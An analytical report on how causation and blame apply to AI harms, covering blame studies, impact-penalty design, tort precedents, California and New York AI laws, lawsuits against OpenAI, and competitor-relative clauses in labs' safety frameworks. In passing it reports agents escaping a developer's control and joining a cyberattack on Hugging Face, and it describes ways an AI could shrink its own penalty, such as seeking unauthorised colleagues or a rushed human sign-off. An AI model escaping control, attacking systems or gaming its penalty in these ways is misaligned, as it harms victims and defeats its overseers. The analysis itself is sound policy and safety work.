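When a second driver was involved, the machine's blame ratings fell between about 38 and 75.6. They would have stayed at 75.6 if participants had simply added the second driver's blame to the machine's, and fallen to about 38 if participants had divided the original amount equally. Figures calculated from the researchers' statistical model put the combined blame for the human and the machine at about 125, so the total was well above 75.6, but each driver's rating was not independent of the other's.

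Having two drivers does not fully explain the drop. In the first study, a machine that filled both roles scored 68. When a human filled the other role, the machine scored 57.2 if it was steering and 53.4 if it was on standby, although the driving errors were the same.

The extra blame for humans doesn't seem to come from a belief that they had more control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. If people assigned blame based only on what each party could have changed, we would expect the opposite. Both papers are about car crashes, and people may react differently when an AI agent deletes a file and its human supervisor fails to notice.

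### Whether a penalty should copy these judgements

Human ratings have an advantage as a basis for an AI's penalty because they do not fall to zero when another agent would have caused the same loss. Designers could train a model on thousands of such ratings and use its predictions to penalise an AI for its part in a joint outcome.

Causal ratings depend on what is normal, so basing penalties on them could reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the AI and the colleague delete the archive at the same moment. In cases like this, participants gave a forbidden act a lower causal rating than an allowed one (3.25 against 4.18). A penalty that copied the ratings would therefore be smaller for an AI that was forbidden to delete the archive than for one that was allowed to.

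The joint case, where both approvals are needed, has a similar problem. When the colleague breaks a rule by approving, people see the AI as less of a cause, but this is when the owners most need the AI to refuse. If the AI's penalty were copied from these judgments, it would get a smaller penalty for approving alongside an unauthorised colleague than alongside an authorised one, so it would have a reason to seek out colleagues who had no right to approve.

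What counts as normal can also change. If an operator's AIs routinely approve deletions, an AI's approval becomes expected. In the sampling model, this lowers the causal strength of the AI's approval in the joint case, provided that the colleague's approval is no more expected than before. If people imagine the colleague approving half the time, the AI's causal strength falls from 0.95 to 0.55 as they go from imagining the AI approving 10% of the time to 90%, even though the owners' loss is the same.

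Designers could instead base the penalty on ratings of blame, which would probably be higher for a forbidden deletion. But then the penalty would depend on who else was involved. Participants blamed the machine less when a human shared control, so an AI could reduce its penalty by getting a person to sign off on its plans, even if that person had no time to read them.

People may have a good reason to judge causes this way. *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (2021) contrasts two hypotheses about what causal judgements are for. One is that they identify relationships that will hold in other circumstances, in which case we would not expect norms to influence them strongly. The other, from Hitchcock and Knobe, is that they pick out suitable places to intervene. That would explain the influence of norms, because when two acts are both needed for an outcome, the obvious remedy is usually to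 stop the one that nobody should have done. A team deciding whose permissions to change after an accident might reasonably follow such judgements. A penalty, however, has to give the AI a reason to hold back regardless of what the colleague does.

Du and Chen's system separates an agent's contribution from its breach of duty, so a designer who wants the AI to obey rules can penalise violations directly. Ratings from the public are more useful for predicting how people will react to an accident. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will tend to blame the human driver, as their participants did. If courts set the safety standards for shared-control cars, manufacturers might then face too little pressure to fix faults in the machine, so the researchers suggest that federal law may have to set them instead.

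## How the law treats several sufficient or several necessary causes

Judges usually tell juries to decide what caused a loss by applying the but-for test. In an overdetermined case, this test would excuse everyone, because each wrongdoer could show that the other's act would have caused the loss anyway. Courts have therefore made exceptions, most famously for fires that merge.

### Merged fires

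In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started one fire, and a second fire of unknown origin approached from another direction. The two joined 940 feet from the plaintiff's property and destroyed it, though either fire alone would have done so. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss. In 1898 the same court had excused another railway in a similar case because nobody knew who had started the other fire.

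The court reasoned mainly that nobody could say which fire had done which part of the damage, and that if each wrongdoer could use the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the owner would get nothing. It recognised a possible defence for a railway whose fire had joined a natural one, or a far larger one that engulfed it, but the railway would have to prove this.

The exception for natural fires is odd as an account of what caused the loss, since the railway's fire does the same thing whether lightning or a careless camper started the other one. It makes more sense if we apply the but-for test to all the wrongful acts as a group. The property would have survived if neither the railway nor the camper had been careless, but lightning would have destroyed it even if the railway had been careful. By the same reasoning, an AI's operator would owe compensation for an archive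 that the AI and a rogue colleague deleted at the same moment, but perhaps not for one that the AI deleted just as a flood destroyed the disk.

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court had already refused to follow the 1898 decision. It approved a jury instruction that made the railway liable if its fire was "a material or substantial element" in the damage. A dissenting justice in the same court's *McCool v. Davis* (1924) cited *Anderson* in asking whether a railway's fires were "a material concurrent cause of the loss". Lawyers call this kind of wording the substantial factor test.

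The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, replaces that test with a narrower rule. If each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. The Restatement applies this rule even when the other cause was innocent or natural, so it drops the exception in *Kingston*.

The words "at the same time" keep preempted causes out of the rule. If the AI deletes the archive at step 3, the colleague's plan to delete it at step 5 is not a cause of the loss, though the plan may still reduce what the AI's operator has to pay. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a power company's bare wire and died of the shock. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if the fall would probably have killed him anyway, the company was liable only for any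 conscious suffering from the shock.

On that approach, the operator might owe the owners only for two steps' use of the archive, close to the penalty of 2 under the inaction baselines. The AI would still be a cause, but of the loss of an archive that was about to disappear. This seems fair if a lawful event was going to destroy the archive. It is harder to defend if the colleague was going to delete it against orders, because the owners could not recover the rest of their loss from a colleague who deleted nothing. The objection in *Kingston* to letting both wrongdoers escape seems just as strong here.

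### Burrage and the mixed drugs

The U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter view of a criminal statute in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka bought a gram of heroin from Marcus Burrage and died after a binge that also included oxycodone and other drugs. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" a drug the defendant supplied. Two experts testified that the heroin contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough.

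The Supreme Court disagreed, because "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause. Its example was a baseball game in which the first batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but nobody would say that of a 5–2 win, even though the run counted towards the score.

The government had argued that a drug should count if it contributed to a mixture that was a but-for cause of death. This resembles Parfit's early view that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful group. The Court noted that a leading tort law textbook had proposed a similar rule, but that no judicial opinion had approved it as of 1984.

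The Court also worried that nobody could say how large a contribution had to be. It contrasted an 1893 Texas decision, which counted any act that "contributed materially" to a result, with a 1991 Arkansas decision, which found no causation where other causes were clearly sufficient and the defendant's act clearly was not. In Halpern's polluted river example, the first company dumped enough to kill the fish by itself and the second did not. The second company could be a cause under the Texas approach but not under the Arkansas one.

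*Burrage* is consistent with the fire cases because the Court left open what happens when two causes are each sufficient. The question did not arise because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. The Court also noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead, a choice of words that matters for the AI laws discussed below.

### Paying the whole and dividing it later

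When several acts are all necessary for a harm, each passes the but-for test, so courts need no exception to it. In *Ellis v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway Co* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1918), two people were injured at a crossing where one company had failed to keep a flagman and another company's conductor failed to check for a train. If either precaution would have prevented the accident, each company's failure was a cause of all the harm.

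Courts have traditionally applied joint and several liability in such cases. The victim can collect the entire loss from any one wrongdoer, but only once. Whoever pays can then usually recover part of it from the others, which lawyers call contribution.

An AI can't be a defendant, so suppose that the AI's operator and the colleague are both at fault for approving the deletion of an archive worth 100. The owners can collect the full 100 from either, but no more than 100 in total. If they collect it from the operator, and a court attributes 70% of the fault to the operator and 30% to the colleague, the operator can recover 30 from the colleague. This combines full counting with shares, because each wrongdoer is liable to the owners for the full 100, but the two wrongdoers then divide that amount between themselves.

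The rule also decides who bears the loss when one wrongdoer has no money. If the colleague cannot pay the 30, the operator must cover it, not the owners. Many US states have limited the rule so that some defendants pay only their own share, which moves that risk back to the victim.

Contribution weakens the incentive that full liability gives. If ten careless operators each expect to pay a tenth of a loss of 100, none has enough reason to run a check that costs 15, as when a penalty is split equally. Full liability gives an operator reason to run the check only if the operator fears that the others won't pay or that a court will find they were careful.

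### When a later act breaks the chain

A defendant whose act passes the but-for test can still avoid liability if the connection to the harm is too remote. Courts treat remoteness as a separate question of legal or proximate cause. If an attacker injures a pedestrian and lightning strikes the pedestrian on the way to the ambulance, the attacker is usually not liable for the lightning injury, even though the pedestrian would not have been there otherwise.

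A later human act can break the chain of causation in the same way, especially if it was deliberate and hard to foresee. Suppose an AI explains the storage system to a colleague, who uses the explanation to destroy the archive. Both acts may have been necessary for the loss, but the operator has a good defence if nothing suggested that the colleague would destroy the archive. The defence is much weaker if the colleague had told the AI about the plan, or if the operator had a duty to guard against this kind of misuse.

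The result is similar to leaving the route through the colleague out of a path-specific effect, but courts have a working rule for when to leave it out, based mainly on what the defendant should have foreseen.

### The causal wording of SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. Neither law gives victims a general right to claim compensation. Their causal wording instead defines a "catastrophic risk", and large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks. California's law is in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

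*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. New York's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses the same definition.

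Neither law defines "materially contribute". The phrase clearly covers a model whose help was one of several necessary contributions. It probably also covers a model whose help was one of several sufficient causes, since *Burrage* contrasts "contributes to" with words that require a but-for cause. But a court might read "materially" as excluding help that made no difference.

Both laws exclude risks from information that the public could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. This addresses a kind of preemption. If a model gives someone a recipe that is also in a library book, the book is the backup cause. The exclusion is broader than the but-for test in that the developer need not show that the user would have found the book, but narrower in that a competitor's chatbot does not count as a source.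 It covers only information, so it would not apply if a model carried out an attack using a published method.

A second exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

New York's original law said much more about people who act after the AI. Under the State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), harm by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if three conditions held:

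1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. Better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

That version also banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the clause could have affected whether a model was released. The 2026 amendment repealed both the clause and the ban. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the broader standard now in both laws leaves out the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" requirements.

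A later human act still matters, but its effect depends on the kind of incident. The part about weapons assumes that a person will use the model's help, so the risk still meets the definition despite that person's choice. The part about cyberattacks applies only without meaningful human oversight, so it would cover an attack by an unsupervised AI but not the same attack under a hacker's close supervision. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm.

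Another causal clause in SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. An employee must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in, for example, a dismissal. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If the report and poor performance were each sufficient reason for the dismissal, the but-for test still protects the developer, but the developer has to prove that it would have dismissed the employee for poor performance alone, much as a railway has to prove that the other fire was natural.

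| Clause | Law | Kind of case it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model "materially contributes" to harm | Both | Joint, and probably overdetermined |
| Information available from another source | Both | Preempted |
| Harm in combination with other software | Both | Joint |
| Cyberattack or crime without human oversight | Both | Excludes some joint cases involving a person |
| Intervening human actor | New York, repealed | Joint |
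| Retaliation that would have happened anyway | California | Overdetermined |

### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Two sets of cases test how the law treats a developer when other acts come between it and the harm. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, and seeks court orders to stop the alleged practices and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. No court has ruled on these allegations.

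California does not need to identify which of the 700 agents made a difference, because it is suing OpenAI, which ran them all, for its own conduct. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. If the attack was foreseeable, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the agents' unexpected behaviour broke the chain of causation.

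OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, which the state cites as evidence. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27. OpenAI has responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That response might help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the problem harder to call unforeseeable.

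In the other cases, a person committed the later act. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has opposed OpenAI's separate argument that the First Amendment protects it. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued the company, according to Cross (2026), *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

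OpenAI's arguments about foresight and duty would apply even if the gunman could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. If he would have carried it out in much the same way without ChatGPT, the widow's claim would also fail the but-for test. The fire cases would not obviously help her, because the railway's fire alone could have destroyed the property, whereas a chatbot's advice could not have killed anyone without the gunman.

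## The argument that someone else would do it anyway

People often defend harmful work by pointing out that someone else would do it if they refused. A chemist might say this about a job making weapons, and an AI developer might say it about releasing a dangerous model. The argument turns a but-for score of zero into a justification. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do it.
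2. What they do will be at least as harmful.
3. So nothing will be worse because I did it.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes something worse.
5. So I do nothing wrong by doing it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such arguments in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* ("It makes no difference whether or not I do it"). His examples include a scientist who develops chemical weapons while agreeing that it would be better if the country did no such research, and the defence of British arms sales to South Africa. Glover points out that somebody will always be willing to work as a contract killer or a torturer, so if the argument succeeds, it excuses almost anything. Most people reject it in those cases, but anyone who judges acts only by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

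### Who would step in, and what they would do

William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, applies the same reasoning to good work. Suppose Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker, but the charity would otherwise hire someone who would save nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves only one extra life a week.

For harmful work, let H be the harm I would do, p the chance that someone would replace me, and R the harm the replacement would do. The harm I add by taking part is

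H − p × R

| Situation | H | p | R | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain replacement, equally harmful | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Likely replacement, equally harmful | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| Certain replacement, half as harmful | 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Certain replacement, more harmful | 100 | 1 | 130 | −30 |

People who use the argument rarely know p or R. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours had helped to popularise the argument, but its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns that nobody should be confident of having little impact without a much more detailed analysis. It suggests asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and notes that someone well suited to a job is probably not especially replaceable.

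The formula also leaves out what the replacement would otherwise have been doing. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls this the iteration effect. If I refuse a job, the person who takes it leaves another job, someone else fills that one, and so on. Suppose the chemist who would replace me at the weapons factory now develops vaccines. My refusal then changes who makes the weapons, but it may also take a good researcher away from the vaccine laboratory. The overall effect depends on every step in the chain, which might end with an unemployed person getting a job.

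Sometimes the replacement would be worse. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, which MacAskill retells, a chemical weapons factory offers a job to George, who deeply opposes such weapons. If George refuses, the factory will hire someone who will pursue the work with far greater zeal. This is the last row of the table, where taking the job reduces the harm, but only if George keeps working with less zeal. If he tries to match the rival's output to keep the job, R is no longer greater than H.

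MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why people admire Schindler.

Even if the total harm would be the same, the victims might be different. MacAskill contrasts two jobs:

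- An engineer at an oil company adds to carbon emissions, which harm everyone slightly. If a replacement would have caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because the engineer took the job.
- A trader speculates on wheat and raises the cost of food for some poor people. A replacement would have made different trades and harmed different people, so some people are worse off because of this trader.

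MacAskill thinks the trader's job can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and either the trader does less harm than a replacement would or donations from the salary do much more good. This defence does not cover working as a contract killer or a concentration camp guard. A similar problem arises if an AI deletes one team's archive when a colleague would otherwise have deleted another team's. The total loss is the same, but the first team loses its archive because of the AI.

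### Side effects, spirals and clean hands

Even if a replacement is certain to do exactly the same work, taking the job can still make things worse, because refusing has effects of its own. Glover's scientist could look for more useful research. Refusing on moral grounds might also make weapons work slightly less respectable among scientists, whereas a rival who missed out on the job would only complain about the shortage of jobs. Refusing would also let the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. And a scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive colleagues every day, and that habit may be hard to keep out of the rest of life.

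Glover describes side effects that feed on themselves, called spirals. If a small party wins fewer votes, more people may think it has no chance and stop voting for it. A run on a currency works the same way. Each lost vote or currency sale may make no noticeable difference by itself, but it adds to a process that can end in collapse.

These side effects do not always favour refusal. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of finding other work. Here the side effects might favour taking the weapons job, and Glover accepts that a consequentialist would then have to approve of taking it.

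Someone who still objects has to reject the idea that an act is wrong only if it makes something worse. Bernard Williams does so by arguing that it matters what George himself does, not only what happens, and that working at the factory would violate George's deepest commitments. Glover discusses a similar idea, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist's statement that lies may come into the world, or even rule it, but not through him.

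Glover objects that following this principle may keep a person's hands clean at other people's expense. In another of Bernard Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. The principle counts in favour of refusing, although all twenty would then die. The principle also assumes that doing harm is worse than deliberately allowing the same harm, which Glover doubts. Finally, he thinks that we may admire people who follow the principle and mistakenly conclude that they acted rightly.

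The excuse that someone else would have done it anyway does not change who caused the harm, whether or not it is a good excuse. Most people seem to give it some weight but not much, as Wu and Gerstenberg found when they varied how easily a village could replace its craftspeople.

The argument can be correct as a claim about outcomes, but only if someone else is certain to do the act, would cause at least as much harm, and would be ready to do it whether or not the first agent was. Refusing must also have no important side effects.

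### Two developers that cite each other

Suppose developers A and B have each built the same dangerous model. If either releases it, the world suffers a harm of 100, and a second release adds nothing. Each developer gains 10 from a release and subtracts only the harm that its own release adds.

| | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | A gets 10, B gets 10; harm 100 | A gets −90, B gets 0; harm 100 |
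| A holds back | A gets 0, B gets −90; harm 100 | A gets 0, B gets 0; harm 0 |

If developer A expects developer B to release, A does better by releasing too, and B reasons the same way about A. Both release, so both predictions are correct. Each can truthfully say that the other would have caused the harm anyway, so each scores 0 for a harm of 100.

But each prediction is true only because the other developer relies on the same prediction. If A had ruled out a release early and B had been able to confirm this, B's release would have scored 100, and B would have held back. A's earlier readiness to release therefore made a difference, even though its release on the day did not.

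In the comments on *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay about AI developers, the essay's author compares a similar situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best if they all go after a stag, but each settles for a hare if the others seem likely to. The hunters can solve this by convincing one another that they will cooperate. This does not work if B does not care about the harm, or would gain more than 100 from a release. B is then ready to act whatever A does, so A's excuse is not circular. To tell the two situations apart, we have to ask what B would do if A were permanently out of the market.

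The same reasoning applies to an AI agent whose impact penalty compares the result of its action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If we replace the developers with two AIs and the release with the deletion of an archive, the table stays the same. Each AI's penalty is zero because the other would have deleted the archive anyway, even if neither AI believes or states that excuse.

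The penalty also fails to account for the circularity. The inaction baseline removes everything the first AI has done since it started, but not the second AI's expectations of systems of that type. If the second AI has seen other copies of the first delete old archives, it will expect another deletion and delete the archive itself, even in the baseline world. The first AI then receives no penalty, although the second AI would have kept the archive if copies of the first never made such deletions. To capture this, designers would have to compare policies rather than single acts, as in the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

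### Competitors' models as the baseline

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will use. Part of this work is measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, the technology of 2023, or the company's own previous model. It can also be a competitor's model, in which case the company measures how much risk its model adds to what others have already released.

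In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 referred explicitly or implicitly to this kind of comparison.

| Company | Provision in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
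| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security levels if publicly available models are similarly capable and less secure |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Compares a model with available tools, including models that anyone can download |
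| Amazon | Asks what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Meta's definition uses the but-for test. If two companies' models could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, the attack would still occur if only one of the models were unavailable. Neither model would then be critical under a literal reading of the definition. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

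Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, had only a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, which it kept in the May 2025 version. It reasoned that if another developer's conduct already posed a serious risk to the world, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

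OpenAI introduced its provision in April 2025, in a section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* on marginal risk. It argued that a less careful developer could raise the baseline risk and so "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". It set several conditions for lowering its own safeguards:

- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards.
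- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The promise to stay above the other developer prevents one kind of race, in which companies keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose two companies have safeguards rated 10 and a third has safeguards rated 4. The first two can both lower theirs to 5, but neither can then use the other's change as a reason to go below 4. The least careful company still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies in the table, Anthropic made a similar promise to stay more conservative than the other developer.

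### Why a small added risk may not be small

To use such a provision honestly, a company has to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether its own model had passed the threshold for stronger safeguards. Judging another company's model is harder, because competitors keep some safeguards secret and others are not visible in a model's behaviour. Commercial pressure also gives the company a reason to overestimate the competitor's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards. An AI has the same bias if it earns more reward by forecasting that its colleague will delete the archive.

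Even with perfect information, a second unsafe model may not be redundant. Williams and colleagues argue that misuse risk stays the same only if criminals know about the competitor's unsafe model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Any of these conditions could fail. A criminal may know only the more famous model, or find a downloadable one too difficult to run. The two models may also have different strengths, so that one can complete a plan that the other can only begin. Both would then be jointly necessary, and each would pass the but-for test.

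The risks of accidents from different AI systems mostly add together. Suppose an unsafe chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000. If a company with 10 million users lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's, it adds about 100 cases, however many the competitor has already caused. The argument from replaceability would apply only to users who would otherwise have gone to the competitor. The risks of losing control of models add together in a similar way. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which could make the combined danger greater than the sum of the separate dangers.

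Small increases in risk also accumulate. If ten companies in turn each raise the total risk by 2%, the total rises by about 22%, but each company can correctly report an increase of 2% because it compares its model with those already available. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

Glover's paper describes a parallel case in which a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, worried about the harm, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of the noticeable harm. By this principle, none of the ten companies can dismiss its 2% as nothing. The principle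 does not cover two developers who would each do all of the harm alone, because a second release could not increase the harm.

*Marginal risk is BS* points out that a company can also split its progress into smaller steps, so that each new model adds less to the one before. A limit on the increase per release would not prevent this. A limit on the increase per month might, but the essay's author had not seen anyone propose one.

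A fixed baseline shows how the increases in risk accumulate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies were inconsistent about which one they used. The choice resembles the one between the starting state and inaction baselines for an impact penalty. After the tenth company's release, risk is 22% higher than in 2023, but other companies caused most of that increase. The release itself raises risk by 2% relative to existing models. The 22% figure is more useful for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable, and the 2% figure for working out what this release added.

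A company that defends itself by pointing to its competitors' conduct may also have trouble in court. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Protecting the worker at only one mine would not have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each mine liable. A developer that had introduced a safeguard and later removed it would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger.

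### When one company's restraint changes little

The companies also have a serious case. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to maintain such a standard unless the whole industry adopts it. Google DeepMind has argued that some protections have much less social value unless every relevant developer uses them. Suppose six companies hold equally dangerous models and a thief needs to steal only one. If one company leaves its model unprotected, better security at any of the other five may achieve little.

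Glover makes a similar point about the question "What if everyone did that?", which people often ask in reply to this excuse. A country that asked this question about nuclear weapons might disarm alone and be destroyed. It would be good if every country disarmed, but one country cannot achieve that by itself.

In an example from a commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe enough that it doesn't. Whichever developer succeeds first decides the outcome.

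| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

If one of the three developers withdrew, the chance of catastrophe would fall by only 2.9 percentage points, but if all three withdrew, it would fall by 89.3 points. The individual reductions add up to about 9 points, so considering one developer at a time leaves out most of the risk. Even a 2.9-point increase in the chance of killing everyone is an enormous harm by any ordinary standard.

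In a variant of the example, the third developer is safer than its rivals, just as George was less zealous than the other applicant. If it had a 20% chance of making its AI safe and was as likely as the others to be first, the chance of catastrophe would be 86.0%, slightly lower than the 86.4% with only two developers, so its participation would help. But if the extra competition reduced each rival's chance of making its AI safe from 10% to 9%, the chance of catastrophe would rise to 86.6%, and the third developer's participation would do harm. The case for a careful developer taking part therefore depends on how its presence affects its rivals, which is hard to measure and easy to leave out.

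### Anthropic's third policy

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original version, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version makes competitors' behaviour part of the policy's basic structure. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

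Its reason is that the overall danger depends on several developers. If one of them paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to George's reason for taking the job. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

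In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic has abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and treats this as a question of trust. The change could also affect competitors. When a developer promises to stop regardless of what competitors do, they have evidence that at least one developer will hold back. They have less reason to expect restraint once the promise depends on their own behaviour, and may feel less need to show any themselves.

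The policy does contain commitments for particular situations. The last column compares each one with the argument that someone else would do it anyway.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead | Nobody else would do it soon |
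| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does | Others would do it more safely |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | None directly |

Anthropic thus promises to delay in two situations where the excuse would be false, but not when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the excuse is most plausible. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other situations too, and the current text adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

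### Changing what the others would do

Developers can use conditional commitments to coordinate the pace of development. In the example with two developers, A could promise to hold back as long as B does, and B could promise the same. If each can check on the other, neither can claim that the other would release the model anyway.

These promises can be circular too. If each developer waits for strong evidence that the other is safe before holding back, both may keep going. One of them has to accept restrictions first, or both have to accept them at the same time. Anthropic's second commitment also requires evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. If there are five such competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it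 is in.

OpenAI slowed its own work in August 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The attack on Hugging Face followed, along with early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

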